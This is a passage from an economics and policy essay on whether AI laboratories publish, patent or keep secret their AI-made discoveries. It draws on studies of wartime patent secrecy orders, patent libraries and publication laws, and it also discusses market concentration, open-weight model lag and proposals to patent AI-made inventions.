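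Publishing also helps a company recruit. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told the news site 36Kr in 2024 that a company loses little by publishing papers and that researchers find it rewarding when others follow their work. He thought secrecy could not hold off competitors for long. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model and an account of its training. DeepSeek was trying to catch up with American companies, which may be why it had less to lose than OpenAI did with GPT-4.

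The most direct commercial reason to publish is sales. A drug company choosing between AI models cannot easily judge their scientific ability from marketing, but it can look at 14 successful protein targets. R&D World likewise presents Anthropic's own drug programme as a way to build credibility with drug companies. The discovery advertises a model that customers must pay to use, so the laboratory can give the discovery away and still make money from it. The Cleveland ironmasters similarly shared furnace designs and profited from their ore. Investors may also have been an audience in 2026, since Anthropic announced its enzyme about a month before its share prospectus became public.

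Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Biologists questioned Anthropic's enzyme claim within days, and cryptographers worked out what its lattice attack did and did not threaten. Outside review matters less for mathematics than it used to, because a laboratory can now check a proof by computer without showing it to anyone. But checking a proof doesn't make it easy to understand. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the mathematician Terence Tao has called big technology companies' AI proofs "toxic waste" because they offer so little understanding.

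None of the companies said they published to stop others from patenting their discoveries, but publishing has that effect anyway. Now that OpenAI's linear programming algorithm is public, a competitor cannot patent it, but could still patent a non-obvious use of it that a person conceived.

A rival could also patent a training method that a laboratory has kept secret, but the laboratories seem willing to take that risk. The rival would struggle to detect infringement inside a laboratory's data centres, whereas publishing the method would reveal it to every competitor at once.

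## What secrecy does to the spread of knowledge

A laboratory that hides a training method from its competitors also hides it from everyone else who might have improved it. Because nobody can observe improvements that never happened, economists have studied periods when a government forced inventors to keep their inventions secret or made patents easier to access.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

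In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret for national defence. An applicant under such an order could not discuss the invention without permission, and the office withheld the patent until it lifted the order. It issued about 11,200 orders during the Second World War, on roughly one application in 25, covering subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. At the end of November 1945 it lifted all but a few hundred of the remaining orders at once. Those it kept mostly concerned nuclear energy.

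Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to measure how secrecy affected follow-on innovation. Like most economists in this field, he used the number of later patents citing an invention as a rough measure. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the important inventions, which received over one and a half times as many citations as others in the same field and year. But how long an invention stayed secret depended mostly on its filing date. Secret inventions filed in 1940 and 1941 waited about two and a half years longer for a patent than ordinary ones did, while those filed in 1945 waited hardly any longer. Gross therefore looked at how the citation gap between secret and ordinary patents changed over the war.

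Among companies without a government research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for changes in ordinary patents. Gross found no such difference for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The difference then faded, so inventors did pick up the ideas once they could read about them.

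Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The citation records begin only in 1947, so they omit the earliest follow-on work, but Gross found a similar pattern when he traced new words from patent titles instead. It is less clear how well the result applies to trade secrets. A company can sell a fibre while keeping its production method secret, and rivals can study the fibre, whereas many of the wartime inventors could sell nothing. Voluntary secrecy may therefore do less damage. But nearly all the wartime inventions became public within a few years, and a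 trade secret may never become public.

Congress extended the power to impose secrecy orders to peacetime in 1951. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they counted citations to the earlier, public patents that the secret ones built on. For example, if a secret radar patent built on a public antenna patent, and secrecy stopped other people from extending the radar work, fewer new patents should cite the antenna patent too. Using only orders that lasted more than three years, they found 505 such earlier patents. They compared these with 1,244 others from the same field and year that had been cited equally often up to the date of the order.

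While the orders were in force, the first group received 1.35 fewer citations per patent. The economists describe this as a fall of about 40%, dividing the loss by the average for both groups. Measured against the comparison group's average of 3.72, the fall is about 36%. A statistical method better suited to counting citations gave them 29%. The first group had not made up the lost citations five years after publication. Orders that lasted less than a year, and so did not delay publication, had no measurable effect.

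Even the lower figure is surprisingly large, since many of the patents that cite an antenna have nothing to do with one particular radar. Part of the fall may come from companies in sensitive fields that kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The economists tested this by counting only citations from companies that did no defence research, and still found a decline. But officials do not impose secrecy orders at random, and matching on field, year and past citations may miss something that made these inventions different. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the vast majority of orders fall on the government's own inventors and its contractors, whose work is not typical. It is therefore more certain that secrecy reduced citations than how much it reduced them.

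### What people learn from reading patents

A secrecy order blocks conversations, sales and conference papers as well as the patent, so these studies can't show how much people learn from the patent itself. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) comes closer to isolating that effect by studying the opening of patent libraries. Before the internet, anyone outside Washington who wanted to search complete patents had to visit one of these libraries. There were 20 in 1975, and the Patent Office added more until every state had one in 1997. Patent rights were the same everywhere, so a new library changed only how easily local people could read patents.

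Patenting within 15 miles of each new patent library rose by between 8 and 20% relative to patenting around other libraries that held government documents, depending on the comparison group. The economists' preferred estimate is 18%, or about three extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. Almost 80% of the increase came from patents containing words that were already used elsewhere in the country but were new to local inventors. Patents containing words that no earlier patent had used did not become more common, so the libraries seem to have been better at spreading known ideas than at prompting wholly new ones.

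Libraries applied to join the programme, and some might have applied just as their local economies were taking off. The economists therefore also compared places that got their libraries early with places that got them later, and the increase was still about 13%. An earlier version of the study, by Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018), found that the advantage of having a library nearby disappeared once the internet arrived, as we would expect if the advantage came from access to the documents.

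The gain was largest in chemistry. In a survey the economists cite, inventors said reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours in chemistry, 8 in process engineering and 3 in electrical engineering. A chemical patent shows the structure of the molecule, which a chemist can use directly, while a circuit patent may describe the idea so generally that an engineer learns little.

The antibiotic Zithromax shows what chemists can learn from a published patent. Pfizer had been looking for a better version of erythromycin since 1974. It had tested more than 2,000 compounds and run eight human trials, and by 1980 it was about to give up. Then its chemists, reading at the Patent Office, found a patent held by Pliva, a Yugoslav company, on a molecule with the properties they wanted. They altered the molecule slightly, and Pfizer applied for its own patent six months after Pliva's appeared. Pfizer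 then agreed a licence with Pliva, and sales of Zithromax later reached $2 billion a year. If Pliva had kept the molecule secret, Pfizer would probably have closed the programme.

Many legal scholars doubt that inventors often learn from patents. Lawyers draft patents to claim as much and reveal as little as they can, and much of what patents contain is available elsewhere. Some companies discourage their engineers from reading patents, because a court can increase the damages if an infringer knew about the patent. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette reviewed both sides of the debate in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (2012). *AI-Generated Inventions* summarises her as arguing that the benefits of disclosure are stronger than most people thought. Gross notes that Ouellette found inventors in nanotechnology using patents for background knowledge.

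The effect of secrecy on the spread of knowledge differs between fields. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) explains that a drug patent must describe how to make the molecule but not how the company found it, and that even companies that use only AI to develop drugs usually leave that out. The rule that an inventor must be human gives them another reason to leave it out. Rai's *The Reliability Response* presents evidence that the fear of losing patents may be making inventors less open about their use of AI. So when a company keeps an AI-made molecule secret instead of patenting it, other chemists don't learn about the molecule, but a patent probably wouldn't have taught them the search method either.

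### Publishing sooner

A 1999 law had the Patent Office start publishing most applications after 18 months, beginning with those filed on 29 November 2000. The office had previously published only granted patents, so the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half on average. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical companies then licensed their inventions about ten months sooner. Many of the new deals came shortly after publication and before the grant, so buyers seem to have been willing to license an invention once they could read a reliable description of it, even before they knew exactly what rights they would get.

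Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with "twin" European ones that the new law did not affect. After the change, the American patents were cited more often and sooner. New patents overlapped less with nearly identical patents and more with distantly related ones, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues interpret these changes as signs that companies were wasting less money on repeating others' research. Baruffaldi and Simeth studied the same law by comparing patents on either side of its starting date. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, Baruffaldi and Simeth also found a substantial increase in the flow of information.

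Hegde and colleagues found that companies spent more on research even though rivals could read about it sooner. Companies that had faced unusually long waits for their patents, and so had their publication dates moved up the most, increased their research spending by about 4%. They still expected to get patents, however. A company that had to publish an AI-made discovery without a patent would give its rivals the same information and have no right to stop them from using it.

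Faster disclosure may also change the kind of research that companies do. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018), an earlier version of the study, contains a model in which earlier disclosure leads to more patents but makes the average one less original and narrower in scope. That would be a drawback, although many small improvements can still add up to a large one.

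### When patents block later work

Patents can help follow-on innovation, but they can also hold it back, as Watt's patent on the separate condenser did in Cornwall. The economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied patents struck down by the US Federal Circuit, which assigns judges to cases at random, and some of its judges are more willing than others to find a patent invalid. Citations to a patent rose by about 50% on average after the court invalidated it. The increase came from computers, electronics and medical instruments, and they found no such effect for drugs or chemicals.

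Those results agree well with the library study. In chemistry, researchers learn a great deal from patents, which block little later work, so a move from patents to secrecy would do the most harm there. Computing patents are less informative and block more, so losing them could speed up later work, provided companies publish their results or competitors can work them out from the product. Patents on human genes also did little damage. Williams, who had studied Celera's contracts, later found with Bhaven Sampat that they had hardly any effect on later research.

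AI could make blocking worse by producing patent applications faster than examiners can judge them. Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke University, thinks the patent system already grants patents on ideas that nobody has shown to work. Duke Law (2025) reports her concern that a flood of speculative AI-made ideas could win patents without adequate scrutiny and deter other people from pursuing them. Strict enforcement of the human-inventor rule would limit such patents, a benefit that people who worry about secrecy tend to overlook.

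### Five laboratories and one problem

Secrecy can also make several companies pay for the same search. Suppose five AI laboratories each spend $10 million a year looking for the same cheaper production method. Each has a steady chance of finding it and would need five years on average. As in the earlier example, the first will succeed after about one year, when the five have spent a total of $50 million. If the finder publishes immediately, the others can stop. If it keeps the method secret, each of the other four will spend another $50 million on average before finding it too, bringing the total to $250 million, which is $200 million more than with publication.

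The finder gets none of that saving. Suppose the method earns $40 million a year while only one company has it, discounted at 10% as before. With four rivals still searching, the secret will last about 15 months on average and is worth about $44 million. If the finder publishes without a patent, and rivals need six months to start using the method, it earns only about $20 million. So it would give up roughly $25 million to save the others $200 million.

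| What the first finder does | Spending by all five laboratories | First finder's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Patents the method, which becomes public after 18 months | $102 million | $346 million |
| Publishes immediately without a patent | $50 million | $20 million |
| Keeps the method secret | $250 million | $44 million |

The reward in the first row assumes that a court would certainly uphold the patent and that the holder would catch every infringer. These assumptions are generous for a production method, and an AI-made discovery can't have a valid patent. The laboratory must then choose between the other two rows, and it will choose secrecy unless it values the prestige of publishing, or the customers publishing might attract, at more than $25 million.

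The four rivals would pay the finder $25 million between them to avoid $200 million of research. But if the finder told them it had succeeded, their own search would become more promising, and they might suspect a bluff. This is a form of Arrow's disclosure paradox.

Requiring the finder to publish without a patent would save the most money once the method was found, but it could stop the search from starting. Each laboratory has a one-in-five chance of being first, so it would expect to earn $4 million and spend $10 million. Under secrecy, a laboratory that doesn't know it has rivals might start anyway, because it expects to keep the method to itself for years.

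The saving also depends on how much luck the search involves. If every laboratory needs between four and six years, the first will finish after about four years and four months, and publication will save only $33 million because the others have nearly finished too. The duplicated spending also has some benefit, since a second finder ends the monopoly, brings prices down, and may find something different, as the two Navier–Stokes teams did.

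Patent publication prevents much less duplicated research when searches are faster. If a search takes five years on average, publication after 18 months saves about 74% of what rivals would otherwise have spent after the first success. If AI cuts the average search to five months, publication saves about 3%, because nearly all the rivals will have found the method before they can read about it. Patent publication may therefore have reduced duplicated research in the 2000s but may do little to reduce it among AI laboratories, which only immediate publication would help much.

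### AI systems as readers

Pfizer's chemists found Pliva's patent by chance. A company today could have an AI system read every new drug patent in the week it appears, suggest similar molecules that the patent does not cover, and predict which of them are worth making. Gene Quinn, the patent lawyer who founded IPWatchdog, warned in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (2026) that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery. His *AI and Drug Patents* (2026) discusses "super-fast followers", competitors who can quickly analyse a published invention and then pursue related molecules and patents of their own.

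Companies have limited ability to protect themselves with broader patent claims. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down patent claims to a whole class of antibodies because Amgen had not taught others how to make the full range. Narrower claims leave competitors more room to develop similar molecules. A competitor must still spend years testing its own molecule, so the first company keeps some of its lead. But the competitor skips much of the early research and may start its trials only months behind.

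A company that fears this can delay its application until it has tested more variants, or patent the whole group at once. It can also keep the molecule secret for as long as possible, which is risky if a rival is close to finding it. This fear is a reason for secrecy even when a chemist conceived the molecule and the patent would be valid. In fields where rivals have strong AI, the human-inventor rule may therefore matter less than the growing risk of showing competitors what to copy.

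The same AI systems make disclosure more useful to everyone else. Legal scholars complain that patents are badly written and that few engineers read them, but a model can search thousands of patents for the few that are relevant. The Patent Library study also suggests that inventors benefit when reading patents becomes easier. It is unclear whether a court would find that a company knew about a patent because its AI system had read it. If courts would, some companies might tell their systems not to read patents, as they have told their engineers.

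Whether AI systems find anything useful in patents depends on what people disclose in them, and AI may lower the quality of those disclosures too. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a paper by Ouellette and two co-authors, who point out that examiners are short of time and often give less attention to the quality of the disclosure than to whether the invention is new. They expect AI-written applications to lead examiners to grant more patents that explain too little. Examiners could also reject good applications because of earlier AI-generated text that seems to describe the same invention but doesn't explain how to make it.

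Defensive publication can also spread little knowledge. A company could publish millions of machine-made molecules without knowing whether any of them works. If a company later found a promising drug among them, it might be unable to patent it and so decide not to test it.

### Results that nobody outside can check

A patent is a weak guarantee that an invention works, because examiners do not test it. But once a result is public, competitors and academics can test it, and competitors have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a rival's claim. If a company keeps the result secret, only its own staff can check it. This hardly matters for a crystal-growing method, since the company sees at once whether the crystals grow. It matters much more for a claim that a molecule is safe, or that a new training method does not make an AI model less reliable in unusual situations, because such mistakes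 may not show up for years.

Companies rarely publish their failures either, and patents never gave them much reason to. If an AI system finds that a promising group of molecules damages the liver, its owner can save money by dropping them and let competitors discover the problem for themselves. If one of the five laboratories in the example reported such a dead end, the other four would save money too. Allowing patents on AI-made discoveries would not make companies report dead ends, because a patent application describes what works.

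## Whether secret discoveries concentrate power

The main argument that secrecy will concentrate power is that a laboratory can use a discovery while hiding it from competitors. If it finds a better training method, its next AI model is stronger, so it wins more customers and finds further improvements sooner. Competitors can't learn from the hidden method, so they fall further behind, until customers and governments have nobody else to turn to. This argument can fail at several points.

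The argument requires that the discovery help its holder make more discoveries. A training method does this directly. A drug molecule earns profits that could pay for research, and a secret routing algorithm saves a delivery company money every year, but neither makes its owner much better at discovering things. The argument is therefore strongest for AI laboratories and their training methods.

A lead in secret discoveries also grows only if the secrets last long enough. Suppose two laboratories are alike except that one holds ten more secret methods than the other. Each starts from a pace of ten discoveries a year, and every secret a laboratory holds makes its research 2% faster. The leader's extra secrets bring it two more discoveries a year than its rival, but it also has more secrets to lose. If the average secret lasts two years, the leader loses about five more a year than its rival,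 and the lead shrinks. If the average secret lasts ten years, it loses only one more, and the lead grows. The two effects balance at five years. In general, the lead grows only if g × b is greater than λ, where g is the starting number of discoveries a year, b is the fraction by which each secret speeds up research, and λ is the *rate of loss*, the fraction of its secrets a laboratory loses each year.

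Better AI speeds up the leader's research and also helps rivals rediscover what the leader keeps secret. METR found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so AI progress does feed back into further progress. But competitors use AI in their research too, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic's lead is growing.

Finally, customers must care about the lead. A bank that wants software to sort its post may be happy with a model several months old if it is much cheaper. The best model is worth far more to someone looking for a security flaw, because finding the flaw second may be worth nothing.

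### When followers learn less from leaders

Economists have studied a similar process in the whole economy. Since about 1980, the largest American firms have taken a growing share of their industries' sales, prices have risen further above costs, wages have fallen as a share of income, and people have started fewer firms. Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, looked for a common cause.

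In their model, two firms compete in each product line and spend money on research to get ahead, while new firms can try to replace them. Sometimes the follower catches up without a breakthrough, for example by copying the leader's technology. The rate at which this happens plays the same role for an industry as λ does for one secret. When the rate falls, leaders stay ahead for longer and can charge more. Followers that are far behind have little reason to do research, and leaders with no close rival have less reason to do it too.

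Akcigit and Ates fitted the model to the US economy of about 1980, then simulated the next three decades, changing company taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entering a market, and the rate at which knowledge spreads from leaders to followers. Slower spread of knowledge did the most to reproduce the trends. EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), which they wrote with a third economist for the Washington think tank, concludes that slower spread can account for most of the trends.

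That share depends on the model, because nobody can measure directly how much followers learn from leaders. The economists inferred the slowdown from its supposed effects, so anything that keeps a follower behind counts as slower diffusion, including data it lacks or regulations it can't afford to meet. They also suspect that patents contribute to the slowdown, because established firms have been accumulating patents and inventors. If they are right, refusing patents on AI-made discoveries could speed up the spread of knowledge. Their work is good evidence that an economy becomes more concentrated when followers learn less, but it doesn't show that trade secrets kept them from learning.

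### Software that rivals cannot copy

The economist James Bessen proposes a cause closer to secrecy, the software that large firms build for their own use. A retailer with thousands of shops can write a system that tracks every item and predicts what each shop will sell, and smaller retailers can't buy it. Bessen (2018) argued that leading firms use such systems to take customers from smaller rivals, and that technical knowledge spreads more slowly as a result, holding back average productivity and widening wage inequality.

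Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, estimated that firms spent $250 billion a year on proprietary software and found that such software explained most of the growth in industry concentration. The four largest firms in each industry gained the most from it. Concentration could also lead to more software spending, since large firms can afford more. To address this, Bessen used a statistical method that relies only on differences in software use that concentration should not have caused, so the result depends on that assumption.

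Leading firms have also become harder to dislodge. According to research associated with Bessen's book *The New Goliaths*, an industry leader's chance of losing its place rose for several decades after 1970 but has fallen sharply since 2000. Leaders that invested more in software and other intangible assets were more likely to keep their places.

Bessen attributes most of the trend to proprietary software, while Akcigit and Ates attribute most of it to followers no longer learning from leaders. Both can be right only if these causes overlap, and they may, because proprietary software could be a large part of why followers stopped learning.

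Bessen attributes the slow spread of leading firms' systems only partly to legal secrecy. In Capitalisn't's *Why software actually slows innovation*, a podcast interview, he said they also spread slowly because the systems, and the organisations and data around them, are very large and complex. A small retailer that stole the program would still lack the data to run it and the staff who understand it. A molecule is much easier to pass on, since a chemist can draw it on a postcard. Bessen's evidence therefore applies better to a laboratory's whole system for training models, including its data, code and thousands of small improvements, than to any single AI-made discovery. AI may also be making complexity a weaker defence against copying, since developers wrote their own versions of Claude Code after it leaked.

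Concentration of this kind can be good for customers at first, as when a retailer grows because its shops rarely run out of anything. Customers lose later if nobody can challenge the retailer when it raises prices.

### How far behind the open models are

Some rivals of AI laboratories release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so there is an unusually clear record of how fast these rivals catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each leading open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

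Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The gap may be wider than these scores suggest, because developers can train their models on public test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

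Secrets as valuable as training methods evidently don't keep rivals out for years. The lag hasn't grown steadily either. Raschka put it at 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out. In the example of the two laboratories, λ would have to be large enough to stop the lead from growing. But the gap in ability can still widen even if the lag stays the same in days. If progress is twice as fast as before, a three-month lag is now as large a gap in ability as a six-month lag was.

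How followers catch up matters because those that depend on distillation, or training on another model's answers, can't learn from a model they can't query. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of distillation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on copying, because it appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences were strengthened. Moonshot attributes the improvement in its earlier K3 model to its own design changes.

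The lag is also counted only from the day a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it three months after release, the laboratory's actual lead was seven months. Laboratories that keep their strongest models in-house would have a longer hidden lead, and nobody could distil those models.

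A firm can keep some advantages even after its ideas spread. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on feedback from their own users. Rivals can rediscover a training method, but they can't rediscover that feedback. A firm can gather it only by having the customers, as Myriad did with its records of rare gene variants. The same article predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive tasks, so the closed laboratories' advantage may be confined to harder work.

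### Money, computing power and laboratories

Even if firms published every secret, a few would still be far ahead of the rest. A university department that knew how OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem couldn't have paid for the several million dollars of computing. In fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, whoever can afford the most computing has an advantage that doesn't depend on patents or secrets.

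In other fields, the scarce resource is a laboratory or a hospital. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that as ideas become almost free to produce, the bottleneck moves to the money and equipment needed to test them. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but somebody still has to make the crystals and measure them. One widely used estimate puts the cost of bringing a new drug to market at $2.6 billion, and the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. At that price, the $7.7 billion that Isomorphic Labs has raised would pay for about three drugs. The estimate includes the cost of failures and of tying up money for years, so the company may manage more, but a small firm with a hundred promising molecules and no money would get none of them to patients.

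Wealth and secrecy also reinforce each other. A method that cuts computing costs is worth most to the laboratory that spends the most, so that laboratory has the most reason to look for it and to hide it. If somebody publishes the method, a small laboratory may be able to train a model that it previously could not quite afford. DeepSeek's published methods helped other laboratories with little computing power in this way.

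### If firms could patent what their AI systems invent

Patents might concentrate ownership too. *AI-Generated Inventions* warns that the owner of a machine that invents cheaply could build an enormous collection of patents. An economic model it cites, by Jay Pil Choi and Heiko Gerlach, shows that when one firm's collection grows, its rival has less reason to develop a new product, because the product may infringe one of the firm's patents even if the rival's engineers invented everything in it themselves.

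A machine that invents at almost no extra cost would also keep producing inventions after the useful ideas ran out. Past some point, its owner would patent them only because a larger collection intimidates competitors. Products such as smartphones already use many separately patented technologies, and manufacturers commonly settle disputes over them by licensing their patents to each other. A new company has no patents to offer in exchange. Firms that make nothing and make their money by suing over patents don't need these licenses, and cheap patents would give them more to sue over.

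These predictions assume that firms can patent AI-made inventions, and they mostly leave out how examiners and courts would respond. According to IPWatchdog's *‘Software Ownership is Killing Innovation’* (2022), Bessen does not expect stronger rights to produce much more licensing, because a firm that uses a technology to stand out from its competitors has little reason to license it to them. A laboratory with a patent on a better training method would be in that position, which is another reason to doubt that patents would spread AI-made discoveries widely.

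### What governments and the public cannot see

Secrets can give a firm political power without market power. Market power lets a firm charge more than it could if it had strong competitors, while political power lets it get its way with people, including those who aren't its customers. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption. A small company that found such a weakness and told nobody could read other people's messages or threaten to publish the method, however few customers it had.

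Patent applications give governments a limited view of such discoveries. US law requires the Patent Office to show defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security, and secrecy orders begin with this review. A firm that doesn't apply for a patent is not subject to it.

Governments can also demand information directly. A drug company has to tell the US regulator how it makes a medicine, even if it hides the method from competitors. The European Union requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models there to document how they trained them and to show regulators the documents on request. No such rule requires a laboratory to report what its models have discovered. US officials learned of the encryption weaknesses because the companies chose to tell them, and METR saw Anthropic's data because Anthropic let it.

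The public usually doesn't find out about trade secrets that a government learns. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn at work, and it exempts trade secrets from public records requests. These protections have a good reason, since firms would otherwise resist inspections. But if only one company and its home government know about a discovery, other countries depend on what those two choose to share. An intelligence agency, for example, might want to keep a flaw in foreign encryption secret so that nobody fixes it.

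Courts do not reliably give outsiders access to secrets either. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes judges who refused to let defendants examine the source code of software that had produced evidence against them. The paper mainly concerns algorithms that discriminate, such as those that decide who sees a job advertisement, and it quotes a lawyer on why victims seldom complain: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Anyone who wants to regulate secret discoveries faces the same difficulty. Legislators deciding whether AI research is moving too fast need the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and they may not know what else to ask for.

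Katyal thinks protecting whistleblowers would help. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. An employee who reports only that the company is becoming too powerful isn't reporting a breach, so the protection would not apply.

Keeping a discovery secret from the public can also limit power. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published their methods for breaking encryption, every criminal and hostile government would have had access to them. Confidential inspection by outsiders, as with drug factories, would address the political danger without spreading the discovery, but competitors would still be unable to use it.

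### Who gains under each arrangement

The table compares what different people can expect when a discovery has a valid patent, stays secret, or is public and free to use.

| | Patent | Secrecy | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm with its own factories, data and customers | Can exclude rivals and build a large collection of patents | Can use the discovery itself without telling anyone | Loses exclusivity but can profit from everyone's discoveries |
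| Small firm that sells discoveries | Has something it can safely show to buyers | Needs a buyer it can trust | Has little to sell |
| Competitors | Can read the discovery at once or within about 18 months, but not use it | Have to find it themselves | Can use it immediately |
| Customers | Pay more until the patent expires | Pay more until a rival catches up | Pay less, if somebody pays for development |
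| Governments and the public | Can see the discovery | See only what the holder reveals or the law demands | Can see the discovery |

Large firms do reasonably well in all three columns. Large software companies gained when the *Alice* ruling weakened patents, which is the closest recent parallel to free use, and they would also own most of the patents if AI-made inventions qualified for them. Small firms that make their money by selling discoveries do badly without patents, so the human-inventor rule is likely to push them toward larger partners even if no discoveries are kept secret.

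Whether a secret or a patent is worse for competitors depends on how quickly they could make the discovery themselves. If they need three months, a rival's secret is better for them than its patent, which would shut them out for up to 20 years. If they need 30 years, the patent is better, because it expires and they can read it in the meantime. Judging by open-weight models, AI laboratories are much closer to three months, so secrecy by itself probably gives the leader less market power than a strong patent on the same training method would. For the public, however, a secret can be worse than a patent. A patent holder's power is visible and ends on a known date, whereas a government has to discover that a secret exists before it can restrain the holder.

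## Rules that would change what firms choose

A government that wants fewer secret discoveries could let firms patent what their AI systems find, pay them to publish it, or order them to reveal it. Most proposals would allow patents. The effect on disclosure would depend on how long firms could otherwise have kept their discoveries secret.

### Which secrets a patent right would draw out

A firm that can choose between a patent and a secret will patent only if the patent is worth more. The table applies the earlier formulas, with a 10% discount rate, to rights of different lengths. The last column is for a training or production method and assumes, as before, that a court has an 80% chance of upholding the patent and that the holder catches one infringer in five.

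| Length of the right | With a certain patent, firms disclose secrets that would last less than | With a method used out of sight, they disclose secrets that would last less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 64 years | 19 months |
| 10 years | 17 years | 14 months |
| 5 years | 6.5 years | 8 months |

For hidden methods, patents mainly lead firms to disclose secrets that would soon have ended anyway. Suppose a training method would stay secret for a year on average. The secret has only a 22% chance of lasting the 18 months until the Patent Office publishes the application. By the time outsiders read the patent, a rival has usually found the method, and the patent bars that rival from using it. Under all three terms, firms still hide a method that would stay secret for ten years, even though outsiders would learn far more from its disclosure.

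Drug companies would patent their drugs under almost any patent term, because chemists can analyse a pill once it is on sale. None of the proposals below would make theorems patentable.

### Patents on AI-made inventions

Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, has the best-known proposal. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, Abbott (2016) proposed that the law treat computers as inventors, to encourage people to build creative ones. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) recommended that a patent on an AI-made invention name the AI system as inventor and belong to the system's owner, unless a contract says otherwise. Abbott warned that without patents, owners might keep such inventions confidential. The patent would name the machine because a person who only typed a request would not deserve the credit.

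When a drug company rents a model, this rule would give the patent to the AI laboratory by default. Anthropic's terms already assign its rights in the output to the customer, so contracts would often transfer the patent to the drug company. But a laboratory that wanted a share of its customers' drugs would have more bargaining power than it does now.

Two patent lawyers, Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, propose in the law review IDEA (2026) that patent applicants no longer have to name inventors. Congress would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, repeal the inventor's oath, and let any owner of an invention apply. One of their examples is the antibiotic DN1. AI models generated nearly 30 million candidate structures, researchers made and tested 22 compounds, and DN1 proved potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers did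 not know its structure until the AI system produced it, so a court might find that no human conceived it. Under the proposal, nobody could challenge a patent on DN1 for naming the wrong inventor. The drawback is that patents would no longer show whether a person or a machine made the invention, while Abbott's version would keep that information.

Either reform would make drug patents safer, but *regulatory exclusivity* already provides some of the same protection. For a US pill with ten years of patent life left at launch and five years of exclusivity, raising the patent's chance of surviving a challenge from 50% to 90% would raise the drug's value at launch from about 5.1 to 6.1 years' profit. That could persuade a company to keep a molecule it was about to drop, but most successful drugs would be profitable either way. Either reform would probably matter more to a small laboratory, which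 could show its molecule to buyers years before launch.

Abbott's stricter test of obviousness would limit what either reform could lead firms to disclose. It would refuse patents on discoveries that a standard AI system could easily reproduce. The discoveries that passed would be hard to find, and a firm that could use one without revealing it would often do better to keep it secret. That leaves patents for discoveries that are hard to find but easy to copy, such as an unusual drug molecule.

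### Credit for setting the problem

Another approach would still require a human inventor but let a smaller contribution qualify. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that *conception* might cover specifying a problem and its constraints, giving feedback and steering AI agents towards an answer. A chemist who chose the protein to target, set limits on toxicity and rejected the AI's first two batches of molecules could then be the inventor of the third.

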